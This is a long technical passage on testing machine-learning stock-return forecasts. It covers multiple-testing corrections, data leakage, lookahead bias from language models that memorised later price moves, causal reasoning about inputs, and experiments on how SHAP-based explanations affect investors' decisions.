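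Zheng tested how well such a hurdle works by simulating 40 strategies, five of which truly made money. When the real signals were fairly weak, picking the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio meant choosing a useless one 24% of the time. Requiring a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.95, along with three simpler checks, cut that to zero, but the procedure selected a strategy in only 4.7% of simulations. With strong signals, picking the highest Sharpe ratio was almost always right, and the checks only caused missed opportunities. When Zheng measured total returns instead of returns relative to the market, market volatility hid the strategies' own performance, and the deflated Sharpe ratio rejected every real signal, including strong ones.

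### Recording every trial

The Bonferroni correction requires the number of tests, and the deflated Sharpe ratio also requires the spread of their results. A fund that records only its successful tests can calculate neither. The count has to include variants, since 50 inputs with four look-back periods each make 200 tests. For each test, the fund should record the date, the exact definition of the input, the sample, the result and the reason for keeping or dropping the input. Without this record, a reviewer who sees a chart of the five most important inputs cannot tell whether analysts began with six candidates or 600.

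In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models that read company news could forecast S&P 500 stocks. They logged every variant they evaluated in a file that nobody could edit afterwards, and used the number of variants to set the deflated Sharpe hurdle. They fixed the analysis before unlocking the 2026 returns, which they did only once.

The researchers' own model produced forecasts that had a daily correlation with stock returns of 0.055 and 0.065 in two validation quarters. In the locked test, from January to July 2026, the correlation fell to 0.020, with a t-statistic of 1.7. Trading conditions chosen on the validation data had Sharpe ratios of up to 6.8 on that data but failed in the test. None of the strategies they specified in advance held up after accounting for trading costs and the deflated Sharpe ratio. Several of the researchers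 work for firms in this business, which makes the negative result more credible.

### Selecting inputs on the full sample

None of these corrections protects against leakage, where a model uses information that nobody had at the time of the forecast. A leaked input outperforms its placebo and survives any correction for the number of trials, because it really is related to returns in the historical data.

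The most common form of leakage is selecting inputs with data from the test period. Suppose a fund has 240 months of returns and 200 useless inputs. It picks the input with the strongest correlation over all 240 months, fits a model on the first 120 and tests it on the last 120. The chosen input's full-sample t-statistic will be about 3.0 in absolute value. The test covers half of those months, so the expected t-statistic there is about 2.1. The useless input will therefore pass the supposedly out-of-sample test more often than not. Careful methods such as the double-selection lasso have the same fault if the analyst runs them on the whole history.

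### Overlapping labels and purged cross-validation

A label is the outcome that a model learns to forecast. If the label is the return over the next 12 months, the labels for January and February share 11 months of returns. Ordinary cross-validation splits the observations at random, fits the model on most of them and tests it on the rest. January could then be in the fitting data and February in the test data, so the model would be tested mostly on returns that were already used to fit it.

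López de Prado's remedy is purged cross-validation:

1. Divide the history into consecutive blocks and hold one out for testing.
2. Purge the fitting data of every observation whose label overlaps a label in the test block.
3. Add an embargo, which removes some further observations just after the test block, because their inputs may still reflect returns from it.
4. Select the inputs and fit the model on what remains, then forecast the test block.
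5. Repeat for each block.

Suppose the test block contains the forecasts made at the start of each month from January 2015 to December 2016. Their labels run until November 2017. The fund must purge the forecasts from February to December 2014 and from January to November 2017. An input such as momentum covers the previous year, so an embargo might also remove the following 12 months.

Even after purging, the model still learns from years after the test block, which no real investor could do, so a walk-forward test imitates trading better. A walk-forward test also needs purging, but only before the test period. Purging also does not add data. A history of 420 months contains only 35 non-overlapping 12-month returns, so a t-statistic that treats the 420 overlapping labels as independent will be far too high.

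### Revised data and same-day prices

Databases often hold the latest version of a figure instead of the first. Statistical agencies revise growth and employment figures, and companies restate their earnings. A backtest can also use an unrevised figure too early, since investors may not see a company's December accounts until March. The fund therefore needs the date each value became public. The list of stocks must also match the date being tested, because today's S&P 500 leaves out companies that have since failed or shrunk. Dehkordi and colleagues used only the companies that were in the index on each day.

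When a model uses same-day prices, its explanation can look impressive even though its forecast is useless. In *Quantifying USA tariffs effect*, Patel (2026) modelled the daily closing levels of the S&P 500 and Australia's main index around the US tariff announcement of April 2025. The best models had an R-squared of 0.98. In the S&P 500 model, the day's high and low had average SHAP values of 386 and 272 index points, compared with 44 for the opening price and almost nothing for volume. Patel found that this ranking was stable when the data were resampled.

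Patel mentions no lag for these prices and interprets them as the day's trading range, so they appear to come from the same day as the close. A closing price must lie between the day's high and low, and neither is final until trading ends. The explanation is probably faithful and certainly stable, but an investor could not have used the forecast.

News raises a similar timing problem. *Stock Price Prediction Using FinBERT-Enhanced Sentiment with SHAP Explainability and Differential Privacy* (2025) moves headlines that appear after the market closes to the next day, and scales the inputs using averages from the fitting data alone. Dehkordi and colleagues also split each day's return at the opening price. The commercial models' readings of news from before the open correlated at about 0.075 with the move from the previous close to the open, but at about zero with the move after it. A backtest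 that measured returns from the previous close would have included gains that no one trading at the open could have made.

### Language models that know what happened next

A news-sentiment input can leak information even when every headline is dated correctly. If a fund uses a language model trained in 2024 to score headlines from 2020, the training data may include later articles about how the share price reacted, in which case the scores partly reflect the outcome. SHAP would correctly show that sentiment drives the forecasts, but in live trading the language model would be scoring headlines whose outcomes were not in its training data.

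Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measured this memory directly. They gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its ticker and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day or whether the model did not know. Their measure of recall is the total probability of the two definite answers:

$$LAP = P_{\text{up}} + P_{\text{down}}$$

The model gave "up" a probability of 0.9999 for Kodak on 29 July 2020 without seeing any news. Kodak's share price roughly quadrupled during that day after news of a government loan. Average recall was well above zero for the years covered by the training data, which ended in December 2023, and fell almost to zero just after that.

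Gao and colleagues then found that the model's headline scores predicted returns better where recall was high. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall strengthened the effect of the score on the next day's return by about a third. The pattern was absent for 2024 headlines, which the model could not have seen in training, but recall hardly varied that year, so this is weaker evidence of memory than it seems. The pattern may also arise because recall is higher on days with important news, which any good reader would find easier to interpret. But recall also predicted returns without any headline, which is hard to explain without memory.

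Training a separate model for each year avoids leaking future information. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained twelve small models on web text with cut-offs from 2013 to 2024, and used them to classify 61,290 headlines as good, bad or neutral for a stock.

| Model that scores each headline | Next-day return per standard deviation of the score | Annual Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on text from before the headline's year | 0.283% | 3.20 |
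| Trained on text up to 2024 | 0.330% | 3.65 |

The part of the later model's score that differed from the earlier model's also predicted returns, adding 0.264% per standard deviation. The bias is therefore real, though most of the predictive power in this test did not depend on it. Some of the gain could also come from the later model being slightly better at processing language.

He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, likewise found that a model restricted to text available at the time did about as well as leading models, and concluded that the bias was modest. Small models probably memorise less than the large commercial ones that many data vendors use, so these estimates may understate the bias in the vendors' products.

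A growing number of language models are trained only on text up to a set date. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) introduced models that follow instructions, including one trained only on text up to 1999, which researchers can test on more than two decades of later news. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes a model with four billion parameters, trained on a trillion words and word fragments in date order, with a version saved at the end of each year up to 2024.

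Hiding the company's name is easier but less reliable. Dehkordi and colleagues removed names, tickers, people, dates and price moves from news items, then asked models to pick the company from four in the same sector. The commercial models were right 62% to 74% of the time, compared with a baseline of 28%. An open model was right only 32% of the time, so the risk of a company being identified depends on the model.

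A fund that buys sentiment scores should ask the vendor which model produced each historical score and when that model's training data ended. If the vendor rescored the whole archive with its latest model, the fund can test the scores without leaked information only on news published after that model's training data ended. The fund could also rescore older news with a model whose training data ended before the news was published, and see how much of the scores' importance remains.

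## Economic and causal reasons for an input

An input that passes the tests for chance and leakage probably did predict returns in the past. Whether it will keep doing so depends on why it worked, and some investors won't use an input until they know why. In a column for Advisor Perspectives (2023), the investment researcher Larry Swedroe asks for an explanation based on risk or investor behaviour for every machine-learning finding, because the methods cannot separate causes from correlations on their own. An article published by Interactive Brokers describes a stricter rule, under which investors favour explanations based on risk, because other investors cannot remove a risk by trading. They accept explanations based on behaviour only if something stops sophisticated investors from correcting the error.

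It is easy to find an economic reason for an input after seeing the results. In the Chinese A-share study, high turnover raised the model's forecasts, and Han and colleagues linked turnover's importance to research on investor attention and on illiquidity. But if investors demand higher returns from stocks that are hard to sell, high turnover should lower the forecast. If the analysts had written down the illiquidity reason and the direction of its expected effect beforehand, the result would have counted against that reason.

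### Risk, error and trading frictions

Most reasons for an input fall into three groups, and each implies something besides the return itself that an analyst can check. The table's examples of risk and error come from *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022), which sorts published predictors by the reasons their discoverers gave.

| Reason | Example | What else should be true | After investors learn of it |
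|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for risk | Companies with a lot of real estate suffer more when productivity falls | The stocks do worst in bad times | The extra return persists |
| Investor error | Investors react too little when a company announces that it will buy back shares | Much of the return arrives with later news, and it is larger where trading against the error is expensive | The extra return shrinks |
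| Trading frictions | Investors pay less for stocks that are hard to sell | The return is highest where trading costs are highest | The extra return persists until trading gets cheaper |

The valuation ratio V could predict returns for more than one of these reasons. Cheap companies may be fragile, or investors may be too pessimistic about them. The fund can check how well cheap stocks performed in past recessions and how much of their return came in the few days around earnings announcements. If they held up well in recessions and gained mostly on those days, investor error is the better explanation.

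### Excluding inputs and fixing signs

The simplest way to use economic and causal reasons in a model is to exclude every input that lacks one. Analysts can also keep an input but fix the sign of its effect, as Campbell and Thompson did with valuation ratios. Over 120 months of a single index, an input with a true correlation of 0.063 gets the wrong sign by chance about one time in four. When the expected sign is positive, requiring a weight of at least zero prevents this error. It also sets the weight of a useless input to zero half the time, which halves the expected squared error in that weight. However, the model will usually drop a real input if the analysts chose the wrong sign.

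A shape restriction can prevent a flexible model's forecast from falling as momentum rises. In a decision tree, the fitting program can reject any split that would break this rule. In an additive model, it can require that the curve for momentum never slope downwards.

Avramov, Cheng and Metzker (2019), in *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions*, tested several machine-learning strategies on US stocks. Their *Internet Appendix to Machine Learning versus Economic Restrictions* includes a rough test of fixed signs. They sorted stocks on each of 94 characteristics, took the signs from the original studies and averaged the 94 long-short portfolios. When larger companies counted for more, the average portfolio earned 0.19% a month from 1987 to 2017, while a portfolio based on an unrestricted linear regression earned 0.08%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When all stocks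 counted equally, the regression portfolio earned 1.22% a month and the average portfolio earned 0.37%. The comparison is somewhat biased in favor of the fixed signs, because many of the original studies had already used data from the test years.

Fixed signs can also exclude useful effects. Avramov (2021) reports in a set of lecture slides, *Machine Learning and the Cross Section of Asset Returns*, that the machine-learning models mostly bought the kinds of stocks favoured in earlier research. But they also bought companies with high investment and volatile share prices, contrary to that research. Avramov suggests that these effects depend on other characteristics or on the state of the economy. A sign restriction would have excluded them without testing them.

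### Machine-learning profits in stocks that are cheap to trade

Analysts can also restrict the test to stocks that are cheap to trade. If a strategy profits from pricing errors that others find too expensive to correct, most of its profit should disappear among these stocks. Avramov, Cheng and Metzker tested this with a three-layer neural network that followed Gu, Kelly and Xiu's design, using the usual rule of buying the tenth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and shorting the tenth with the lowest.

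They then removed microcaps, meaning companies small enough to fall in the bottom fifth of the New York Stock Exchange by size. In another version they kept only companies with a credit rating, and in the strictest they also dropped companies from a year before to a year after a rating downgrade. The table gives monthly returns with all stocks weighted equally. The right-hand column shows the return left after subtracting what an investor could have earned from six well-known factors: the market, size, value, momentum, profitability and investment.

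| Stocks | Return | After adjusting for six factors |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.47% | 2.24% |
| Without microcaps | 1.24% | 0.35% |
| With a credit rating | 1.37% | 0.65% |
| Rated, without downgrades | 0.67% | −0.03% |

Part of the loss arises because the network was trained on data that included microcaps but traded only larger companies. When Avramov and colleagues trained it without microcaps, the return on the remaining stocks rose from 1.24% to 1.51%. A fund that does not trade microcaps should therefore also exclude them from the training data.

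The last row of the table exaggerates the effect of distress. No investor knows a year ahead which companies an agency will downgrade. Poor returns help to cause downgrades, so excluding downgraded companies removes many of the worst performers after the fact. Among rated companies, excluding the downgraded ones raised the return of the 10% with the lowest forecasts from 0.06% to 1.10% a month. Many of the excluded companies were ones that the network had correctly shorted.

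Microcaps are a fairer test because an investor can see a company's size in advance. The next table compares four models on that basis, with larger companies counting for more and returns adjusted for the six factors. The break-even cost is the trading cost, as a share of turnover, that would reduce the adjusted return to zero.

| Model | All stocks | Without microcaps | Break-even cost without microcaps |
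|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.92% | 0.31% | 0.36% |
| Competing neural networks | 1.87% | 0.55% | 0.34% |
| Conditional autoencoder | 0.75% | 0.39% | 0.26% |
| Instrumented principal components | 0.62% | 0.61% | 0.54% |

Avramov cites earlier research estimating that such trading costs more than 0.5%, so only the last model might have broken even after the adjustment. That model is linear, and each stock's exposure to a few common factors depends on the company's characteristics. Like the two models above it in the table, it assumes that no riskless profits exist, so that assumption cannot explain why only the last model kept its return when microcaps were excluded.

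The pattern fits an explanation in which investors misprice stocks and trading frictions keep others from correcting the prices. The neural network's portfolio also earned roughly 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points more a month after periods of high expected market volatility, when trading against mispricing is riskier. Compensation for market risk explains the returns less well, because the portfolio gained 4.10% in the crisis period while the market lost 6.95%. The portfolio may still have carried some other risk that did not materialise in those years.

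Avramov and colleagues found that the strategies had low downside risk and remained profitable in recent years and in long positions, which matters to funds that cannot short. However, an importance ranking from the unrestricted model mostly explains profits that a large fund could not have earned.

### Confounders and colliders

In *Causal Factor Investing* (2023), López de Prado argues that a plausible story is not enough to justify an input. Researchers should state which variables cause which, and choose the inputs of a regression accordingly. In his view, factor research produces false findings because researchers try too many ideas and because they put the wrong set of variables in the regression, an error that more data cannot fix. He and Vincent Zoonekynd have argued that choosing the wrong variables helps explain the disappointing returns of factor funds.

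The argument depends on the difference between a confounder and a collider. A confounder is a common cause of an input and the return. Suppose, with invented numbers, that profitable companies invest more and also earn higher returns, while investment itself lowers returns:

investment ← profitability → return, and investment → return

With investment $x$, profitability $z$ and return $r$ all in standard deviations,

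$$x = 0.8\,z + \text{noise}, \qquad r = -0.05\,x + 0.10\,z + \text{noise}$$

A regression on investment alone gives it a weight of −0.05 + 0.8 × 0.10, or +0.03, because the weight includes some of profitability's effect. Adding profitability raises the R-squared from 0.09% to 0.45% and changes investment's weight to −0.05, its true effect. Profitability is a confounder, so the analyst should add it to the regression.

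A collider is a common effect of two variables. Suppose momentum $x$ raises the month's return slightly, and analysts give high ratings at the end of the month to stocks with high momentum and to stocks that have just risen:

momentum → month-end rating ← return, and momentum → return

$$r = 0.06\,x + \text{noise}, \qquad c = x + r + \text{noise}$$

If the noise in the rating $c$ has a variance of 1, a regression on both inputs gives

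$$\hat r = -0.47\,x + 0.50\,c$$

Controlling for the rating raises the R-squared from 0.36% to 50% and makes momentum appear to lower returns, although momentum raises returns for every stock. This happens because, of two stocks with the same rating, the one with lower momentum usually needed a higher return that month to earn it. Excluding downgraded companies creates a similar problem, because the stocks' returns helped to cause the downgrades.

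The month-end rating is also leaked information, and an analyst who checks dates would catch it. A rating published before the month begins is harder to spot. Suppose it combines momentum with the analysts' private news $n$, which will affect the coming return:

momentum → earlier rating ← news → return, and momentum → return

$$c = x + n, \qquad r = 0.06\,x + 0.10\,n + \text{noise}$$

The regression now gives $\hat r = -0.04\,x + 0.10\,c$, because subtracting momentum from the rating recovers the news.

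| Added variable | Input's weight before | Input's weight after | True effect | R² before | R² after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profitability (confounder) | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.09% | 0.45% |
| Month-end rating (collider) | +0.06 | −0.47 | +0.06 | 0.36% | 50% |
| Earlier rating (collider) | +0.06 | −0.04 | +0.06 | 0.36% | 1.36% |

In each case, adding a variable improves the fit and reverses the sign of the weight, but the weight moves to the true effect only when the added variable is a confounder. The analyst needs to know how the ratings came about to determine which case applies, because neither R-squared nor a t-statistic distinguishes between them.

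### When a forecaster needs the cause

The usual reply is that a forecaster needs only association, not causation. The earlier rating supports this because it is available in time for the forecast and raises the R-squared from 0.36% to 1.36% on both old and new data. A fund that trades on the whole forecast should include the rating, even though doing so gives momentum's weight the wrong sign.

The reply fails if the fund acts on one weight by itself. A factor fund that saw a weight of −0.04 on momentum might buy low-momentum stocks without regard to their ratings. If monthly returns have a standard deviation of 10%, the fund would lose about 0.6 percentage points a month for each standard deviation of momentum it gave up. López de Prado's argument is strongest against funds like this, which choose their exposures one at a time.

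The model also fails when the process behind an input changes. If analysts stop rewarding momentum and rate stocks on news alone, the old model will still subtract momentum from the rating. Its R-squared will fall from 1.36% to 0.36%, no better than momentum alone, although momentum and news affect returns as before. A modeler with a causal diagram would know to refit the model when the rating method changes, while one with only a backtest would discover the problem only after losses.

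A client may also ask what would happen to the forecast return if a company cut its investment. This question is about an intervention, so it can't be answered from an association. SHAP doesn't help because it shows how the model uses its inputs, not what causes returns in the market.

Causal methods need their own assumptions. Neupane, Sapkota and Prajapati (2025), in *Beyond the Numbers*, studied whether the tone of quarterly reports affects the profitability of Nepalese financial institutions. They analyzed positive or negative tone as if it were a medical treatment, using a causal forest, a method based on the random forest that estimates how an effect differs between companies. The method assumes unconfoundedness, meaning that among companies with the same measured characteristics, tone is unrelated to how each would have performed under either tone. But managers write reports after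 seeing their results, so profitability may determine the tone. A causal forest cannot detect this from the data alone, so the reliability of its estimate depends on whether the assumed causal diagram is correct.

### Published predictors against blind data mining

If having a good reason for a predictor helps to identify lasting relationships, predictors with a published explanation should remain more reliable than ones found by blind search. Chen and colleagues tested this on 173 predictors from academic journals. For the blind search, they took 242 variables, almost all from company accounts, and formed 29,315 ratios and scaled changes without considering whether any made sense.

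For each published predictor, they searched these candidates over the same years as the original study and selected every one with an absolute t-statistic above 2, usually about 6,000. They scaled all returns to average 1% a month in the original sample, then compared returns after that sample ended. The published predictors kept 53% of their return and the mined ones 51%.

The comparison also held for the two most famous predictors. After 1990, the ratio of book value to market value earned 0.61% a month, against 0.65% for mined ratios with similar original results. Momentum earned 0.72%, against 0.52% for its matches. Using data up to 1980, decades before some of these ideas appeared in journals, blind search also linked heavy investment, share issuance and growing inventories to low returns.

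Chen and colleagues also read each paper for its explanation of why the predictor worked. They classed 34 predictors as compensation for risk and 105 as investor error, while the papers on the other 34 didn't favor either explanation. After the original sample period, returns fell by 66% for the risk-based predictors and by 43% for the rest. The difference between the two groups is only about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. But the fall for the risk-based predictors was highly significant, and they did no better than predictors found by data mining over the same years.

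Mathematical rigour did not help either. Only 24 predictors had a formal model, and those with more detailed models kept less of their return. The real-estate predictor had an elaborate model calibrated to match the US economy, yet it earned just 0.08% a month from 2005 to 2023. The trend is weak evidence, though, because the most detailed group had only six models.

Chen and colleagues offer a simple explanation. A predictor's past return is the sum of a stable part and luck:

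$$\bar r_{\text{past}} = \mu + \varepsilon$$

Theory helps only if it leads to predictors with a larger $\mu$ than others with the same past return. They conclude that journals have probably mislabelled errors as risks. They argue that if investors had believed the risk explanations, those investors would have sold the risky stocks, and the extra return would have grown after publication. A milder interpretation is that some of the risks were real but investors came to demand a lower return for bearing them. The results cannot rule this out, but a fund that relied on the extra return would have earned less than expected either way.

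One test by Chen and colleagues does support requiring a minimal economic reason for an input. They formed 3,160 portfolios from the letters in companies' ticker symbols and kept those with t-statistics above 2. The later returns of these portfolios were about zero. Accounting ratios worked even when the screen used little more than the sign of past returns, although they then did moderately worse than published predictors. Chen and colleagues infer that the kind of data matters, not the number of candidates. That holds for the average of all the candidates that pass the screen, but a fund that keeps only the best of 200 trials still has to allow for the part luck played in that result.

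Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) applied machine learning to a large set of accounting signals that investors could have built at the time. The profits were positive and significant but clearly weaker than in studies that used published predictors. They attribute the gap to hindsight, because the earlier studies tested their models on years before anyone had discovered many of those predictors. The published list's apparent advantage may therefore come from when researchers compiled it rather than from the reasons given for its predictors.

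The newest version of the paper by Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann keeps the main result but qualifies it. Its conclusion, as quoted on the blog himaginary (2026), reports a modest advantage for research that took no position on why a predictor works, and limits the finding to predictors used one at a time and to papers published between 1973 and 2016. Theory might help more in a model that combines hundreds of inputs, for example through sign restrictions, but this comparison does not test that.

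### How much weight a reason deserves

This evidence does not support lowering the statistical threshold for inputs that have a plausible explanation. Harvey and colleagues would allow a somewhat lower threshold for factors derived from theory, but the published explanations, particularly those based on risk, did not make predictors last. The lack of an agreed explanation is also not enough to exclude an input that passes on recent data and in stocks the fund can trade, because predictors without an agreed explanation did at least as well.

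A written reason helps the fund decide which data to search, which sign to expect and what to do when an input starts losing money. If the fund holds V as payment for risk, it should expect a loss in a recession, and dropping V then would mean bearing the risk without collecting the payment. If it holds V because investors are too pessimistic, a long decline in ordinary times suggests that others have learned to exploit the error, and the fund should reduce V's weight. The fund has to choose between these reasons before the loss, because afterwards it can always find one that justifies what it wants to do.

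## Explanations that people can use

An explanation can describe the model accurately, remain stable and involve an input that makes economic sense, yet still not help its reader make a decision. A portfolio manager must decide whether to act on a forecast, a validator whether to approve the model, and a client whether to stay invested. Researchers have often asked people whether they like or trust an explanation, but have less often tested whether it improves their decisions.

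### One forecast for three readers

The stock in the earlier SHAP example has a forecast return of 1.7% for next month, compared with 1.0% for the average stock. Momentum adds 1.2 percentage points and the valuation ratio V subtracts 0.5. A fund could explain the forecast in three ways.

| Reader | Explanation | Decision it should help with |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio manager | Strong momentum adds 1.2 points and an expensive share price takes off 0.5. With average momentum, the forecast would be only 0.5%. | Whether to buy, and when to sell |
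| Validator | These are interventional SHAP values, measured against the average stock. All the momentum weight is on M1. M2 is identical, so the weight may move there at the next refit. | Whether to approve the model, and what to monitor |
| Client | We hold this stock mainly because its price has risen strongly over the past year, although it is not cheap. Stocks with forecasts like this beat the average in about 53 months out of 100. | Whether the strategy suits them |

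The client's figure assumes that the forecast is sound and that monthly returns have a standard deviation of 10%. The manager needs that figure too, but a SHAP chart doesn't show it.

### Choosing inputs that readers understand

A short explanation still fails if the reader doesn't know what the inputs are. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) therefore made understandability part of the selection rule in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*. They used one dataset on telecom customers who might switch provider and another on physical signs of smoking. Members of the public rated the inputs on a questionnaire, with about 30 ratings per input.

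The researchers first ranked the inputs by backward elimination with a random forest. They kept those above the point where importance dropped off, which left nine telecom inputs and eight medical ones. From these they chose the five with the highest average ratings. A second model used the five most important inputs regardless of ratings. In the smoking data, choosing by ratings replaced two blood measurements, GTP and serum creatinine, with age and weight.

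The next table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on "yes" cases and on "no" cases.

| Inputs | Telecom | Smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Five important and understandable | 75.3% | 75.5% |
| Five most important | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| All | 73.3% | 83.1% |

Using an understandable model lowered performance by almost nothing, but keeping only five inputs seems to have lowered it by more than seven points in the smoking data. That second comparison is rough because the model with all the inputs used default settings, while the others were tuned.

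The new explanations helped readers, though it is unclear how much. When 60 people chose between paired explanations, they said they understood the new version better in 185 of 300 telecom choices and 200 of 300 medical ones. When another 59 people rated the explanations separately on a scale from 10 to 50, the new versions scored only 1.03 and 0.08 points higher, and neither difference was statistically significant. Nobody tested whether the readers had understood the explanations correctly.

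These results may not carry over to market forecasts. When several inputs are strong, swapping one for another reduces accuracy only slightly, but in the fund's model, replacing V with a familiar but useless input would lower the R-squared from 0.7% to 0.4%. The rule also ignores redundancy, so it could keep both M1 and M2 because readers find them equally clear. A fund could use the rule to choose between inputs that forecast about equally well.

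### From SHAP values to prose

Software can turn SHAP values into sentences without a language model. Rossberg and colleagues used a template to state the prediction, list the inputs supporting it in order of importance, and then list those against it. A language model can write more naturally and adapt the text to the reader. The usual method is to put the forecast, the input values and the SHAP values in a prompt and ask for a short explanation in plain language.

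The model that writes the explanation may not follow the numbers it receives. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, checked one explanation of a credit decision. An applicant with an income of $92,000 had asked to borrow $92,000, and the credit model estimated a 94% risk of default. The explanation attributed the high risk to the applicant's age, income and business purpose, all of which had lowered the estimate. It omitted the size of the loan, which had raised the estimate nearly three times as much as any other input.

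Pratama and Tseng suggest that the language model relied on general associations about credit instead of the figures. They used Microsoft's phi-2, which is tiny by current standards, so newer models probably make this mistake less often. A single case also doesn't show how often the mistake happens. But the errors occurred even though the prompt contained the usual precautions, including a short list of inputs and instructions not to infer anything.

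### Narratives of stock forecasts

Kim and colleagues, whose monthly SHAP shares provided the alarm described earlier, tested a way to prevent such errors in stock forecasts. The average correlation between their model's ranking of stocks and the actual ranking by next month's return was 0.036, compared with 0.017 for a linear regression. To explain a forecast:

1. A program calculates the SHAP values for the stock and each input's share of total importance over the past six months.
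2. It stores every fact in a registry with an identification code.
3. A language model receives some of these facts and writes a narrative, along with a list of its factual claims and the code supporting each one.
4. A second program compares the claims with the registry.

The main measure, evidence faithfulness, is the share of factual claims that cite permitted evidence and match it. The baseline gave the language model only the raw monthly shares, so the model had to work out any trends itself. The other versions added facts that ordinary software had calculated. The table gives the results for the largest model tested, Qwen3-32B-Instruct.

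| Evidence supplied | Faithful claims | Trends correct | Changes in order correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw monthly shares | 69.6% | 34.0% | 52.5% |
| Plus calculated changes and trends | 90.3% | 99.0% | 57.3% |
| Plus which inputs had overtaken others | 99.6% | 93.1% | 100% |
| Plus similar past periods | 98.9% | 90.0% | 100% |

The gain came from no longer having the language model do the arithmetic. Two smaller Qwen3 models also improved, one from 71.9% to almost 100% and the other from 82.6% to 96.9%. The later fall in correct trends is probably harmless, because in a sample of 400 cases, the output for every apparent failure included the change in importance but did not list it as a "trend".

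The measure checks the list of claims but not the prose, so Kim and colleagues had another language model, Claude Opus 5, read two narratives for each of the 400 cases, one with the similar past periods and one without. It recovered the correct direction of change from 399 of the 400 narratives of each kind, but gave them only about 2 out of 5 for combining the facts into a coherent interpretation. A template that inserted the same facts would be completely faithful, so a language model is worth using only if it adds something a template cannot.

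For each forecast, the program found five earlier periods in which the SHAP shares had changed in a similar way, and added to the narrative how the model and the market did afterwards. Ten non-experts interested in investing each compared narratives with and without this history for two stocks. Their average rating was 3.62 out of 5 with the history and 3.16 without it. With only 20 pairs and widely varying scores, the difference could be due to chance.

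The history also barely helped predict the market. In the validation period, average returns after the five selected periods differed from the actual market return by 4.00 percentage points on average, compared with 4.04 for randomly chosen periods. If the higher ratings reflected a real effect, readers found the narrative more useful for decisions because of information that had almost no predictive value.

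### Errors to check for

A firm can check every narrative automatically before anyone reads it. The examples below all misdescribe the stock with the 1.7% forecast.

| Error | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign | Its valuation also supports the forecast. | Compare each stated direction with the sign of the SHAP value |
| Wrong order | Valuation matters most, followed by momentum. | Compare the order with the sizes of the SHAP values |
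| Omitted input | The forecast is high because of momentum. | Require the largest contribution on each side |
| Invented cause | Momentum is strong because investors expect a takeover. | Reject any reason that is not in the supplied evidence |

Pratama and Tseng propose checking that the narrative names only inputs from the prompt, gives each the right direction and includes the most important one. These checks would have blocked their faulty credit explanation, but the sentence about a takeover would pass, because momentum is a real input and its direction is right. Kim and colleagues' method would catch that sentence only if the language model listed the takeover among its claims. A reviewer therefore still has to read a sample of the narratives. When a narrative fails a check, the firm can send the template version instead.

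### Experiments with stock forecasts

Few experiments have measured how explanations of market forecasts affect people's decisions, and the main ones used novices. *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* (Biran and McKeown, 2017) tested 33 crowd workers with no special investment experience. The workers saw two-week forecasts for 487 S&P 500 companies, all made on 7 July 2016, and decided whether to buy each anonymous stock. Some forecasts came with a chart of the main inputs, a written explanation or both.

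| Shown with the forecast | Correct decisions | Said it helped | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% | 45.8% | 2.54 |
| Chart | 28.7% | 78.4% | 3.17 |
| Text | 29.1% | 75.4% | 3.21 |
| Both | 32.2% | 84.4% | 3.38 |

Explanations raised accuracy, but every group did much worse than a coin toss. The published figures imply that about 79% of the stocks rose, so a worker who bought everything would have been right 79% of the time. The workers bought about 22% of the stocks with no explanation and 31% with both kinds of explanation. Buying those extra stocks at random would have raised accuracy by about five percentage points. Most of the eight-point gain could therefore have come from buying more in a rising market rather than from judging the forecasts better.

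*Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023) tested 184 people with little or no trading experience. Each made four buy-or-sell decisions and earned a £0.50 bonus for each correct one. They saw a price chart, a random forest's forecast for the coming week and the model's confidence. The forecast came with a table of similar past cases, a table coloured by SHAP values, a rule taken from the model, or no explanation. The results table shows the share of correct decisions. Figures marked "about" are estimates derived from the published regression.

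| Explanation | Low model confidence | High model confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | about 37% |
| Similar past cases | about 48% | 43.0% |
| SHAP values | about 38% | 52.5% |
| Rule | about 41% | 50.5% |

Cau and colleagues conclude that an interface should show SHAP values or rules when the model's confidence is high and no explanation when it is low. The effect of the explanations varied with confidence, and this interaction was statistically significant. But each row averages about 45%, so none of the explanations improved decisions overall.

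The study's design also limits how widely its advice about confidence applies. The researchers chose equal numbers of correct and incorrect forecasts at each confidence level, so anyone who always followed the model would have been right half the time. In real use, confident forecasts should be right more often, which could change the effect of explaining them.

### Trust without better decisions

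Other experiments measured whether people accept advice rather than whether they decide well. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021) had participants run a virtual lemonade stand for small amounts of real money. An adviser recommended how many cups to make. Some participants saw only the recommendation, while others also read either that it used their past sales and market demand or that it was 90% certain. The advice was equally good in every group.

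The statement of certainty made people more willing to take the advice at first. After the adviser made one disastrous recommendation, fuller explanations reduced the number of people who stopped using it. Participants were also willing to pay more for algorithmic advice that came with an explanation. The explanations didn't help people tell good recommendations from bad ones, so the extra trust did not reflect better judgement.

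The source and tone of advice matter too. *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (University of Auckland, 2024) describes a study of 3,600 Americans in which people preferred human forecasts of the S&P 500 to AI ones. *Beyond Turing Test* (2024) found that stock analyses written by GPT-4 changed the decisions of amateurs more than those of experienced investors. Investors decided accurately after reading neutral summaries, but analyses that argued for a position may have made them less accurate.

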